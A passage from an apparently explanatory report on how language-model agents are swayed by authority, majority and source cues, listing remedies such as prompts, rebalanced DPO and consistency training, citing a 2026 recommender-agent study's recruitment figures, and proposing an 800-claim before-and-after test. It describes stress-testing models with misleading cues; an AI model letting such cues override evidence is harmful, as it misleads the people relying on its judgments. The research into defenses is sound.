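| Telling the model not to favour any source | Select news articles |
| Correcting assumptions about shops, rebalanced DPO | Select products |
| Anti-repetition prompt, Schuster's training method | Choose between contradictory invented facts |
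| Instructions to resist a group, consistency training, Wang's training method | Answer questions that have a known right answer |
| Warnings and training on false notices | Rate credibility, then act |

Another selection study, *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), used fine-tuning to protect agents that review papers or recruit staff. In recruitment, the share of choices that withstood an authority cue rose from 86.0% to 97.0%, and the share that withstood a majority cue rose from 80.5% to 91.5%.

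A remedy that works when a model chooses between products may not work when it judges whether a claim is true. An agent that no longer favours Amazon has stopped using a shop's name to choose between similar products. A fact-checker has to decide whether a single claim is true, and the source may be some of the best evidence available. The exam questions are closer to fact-checking because they have right answers, but a suggested option is a much less subtle cue than an account's verification badge.

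None of these experiments tested a remedy on real social media claims with a badge or like count as the cue. Researchers could do this by running the 800-claim test outlined earlier both before and after applying a remedy. If the remedy worked, a badge that the prompt describes as uninformative would no longer affect the verdict, but two earlier posts rated false would still count against the poster.
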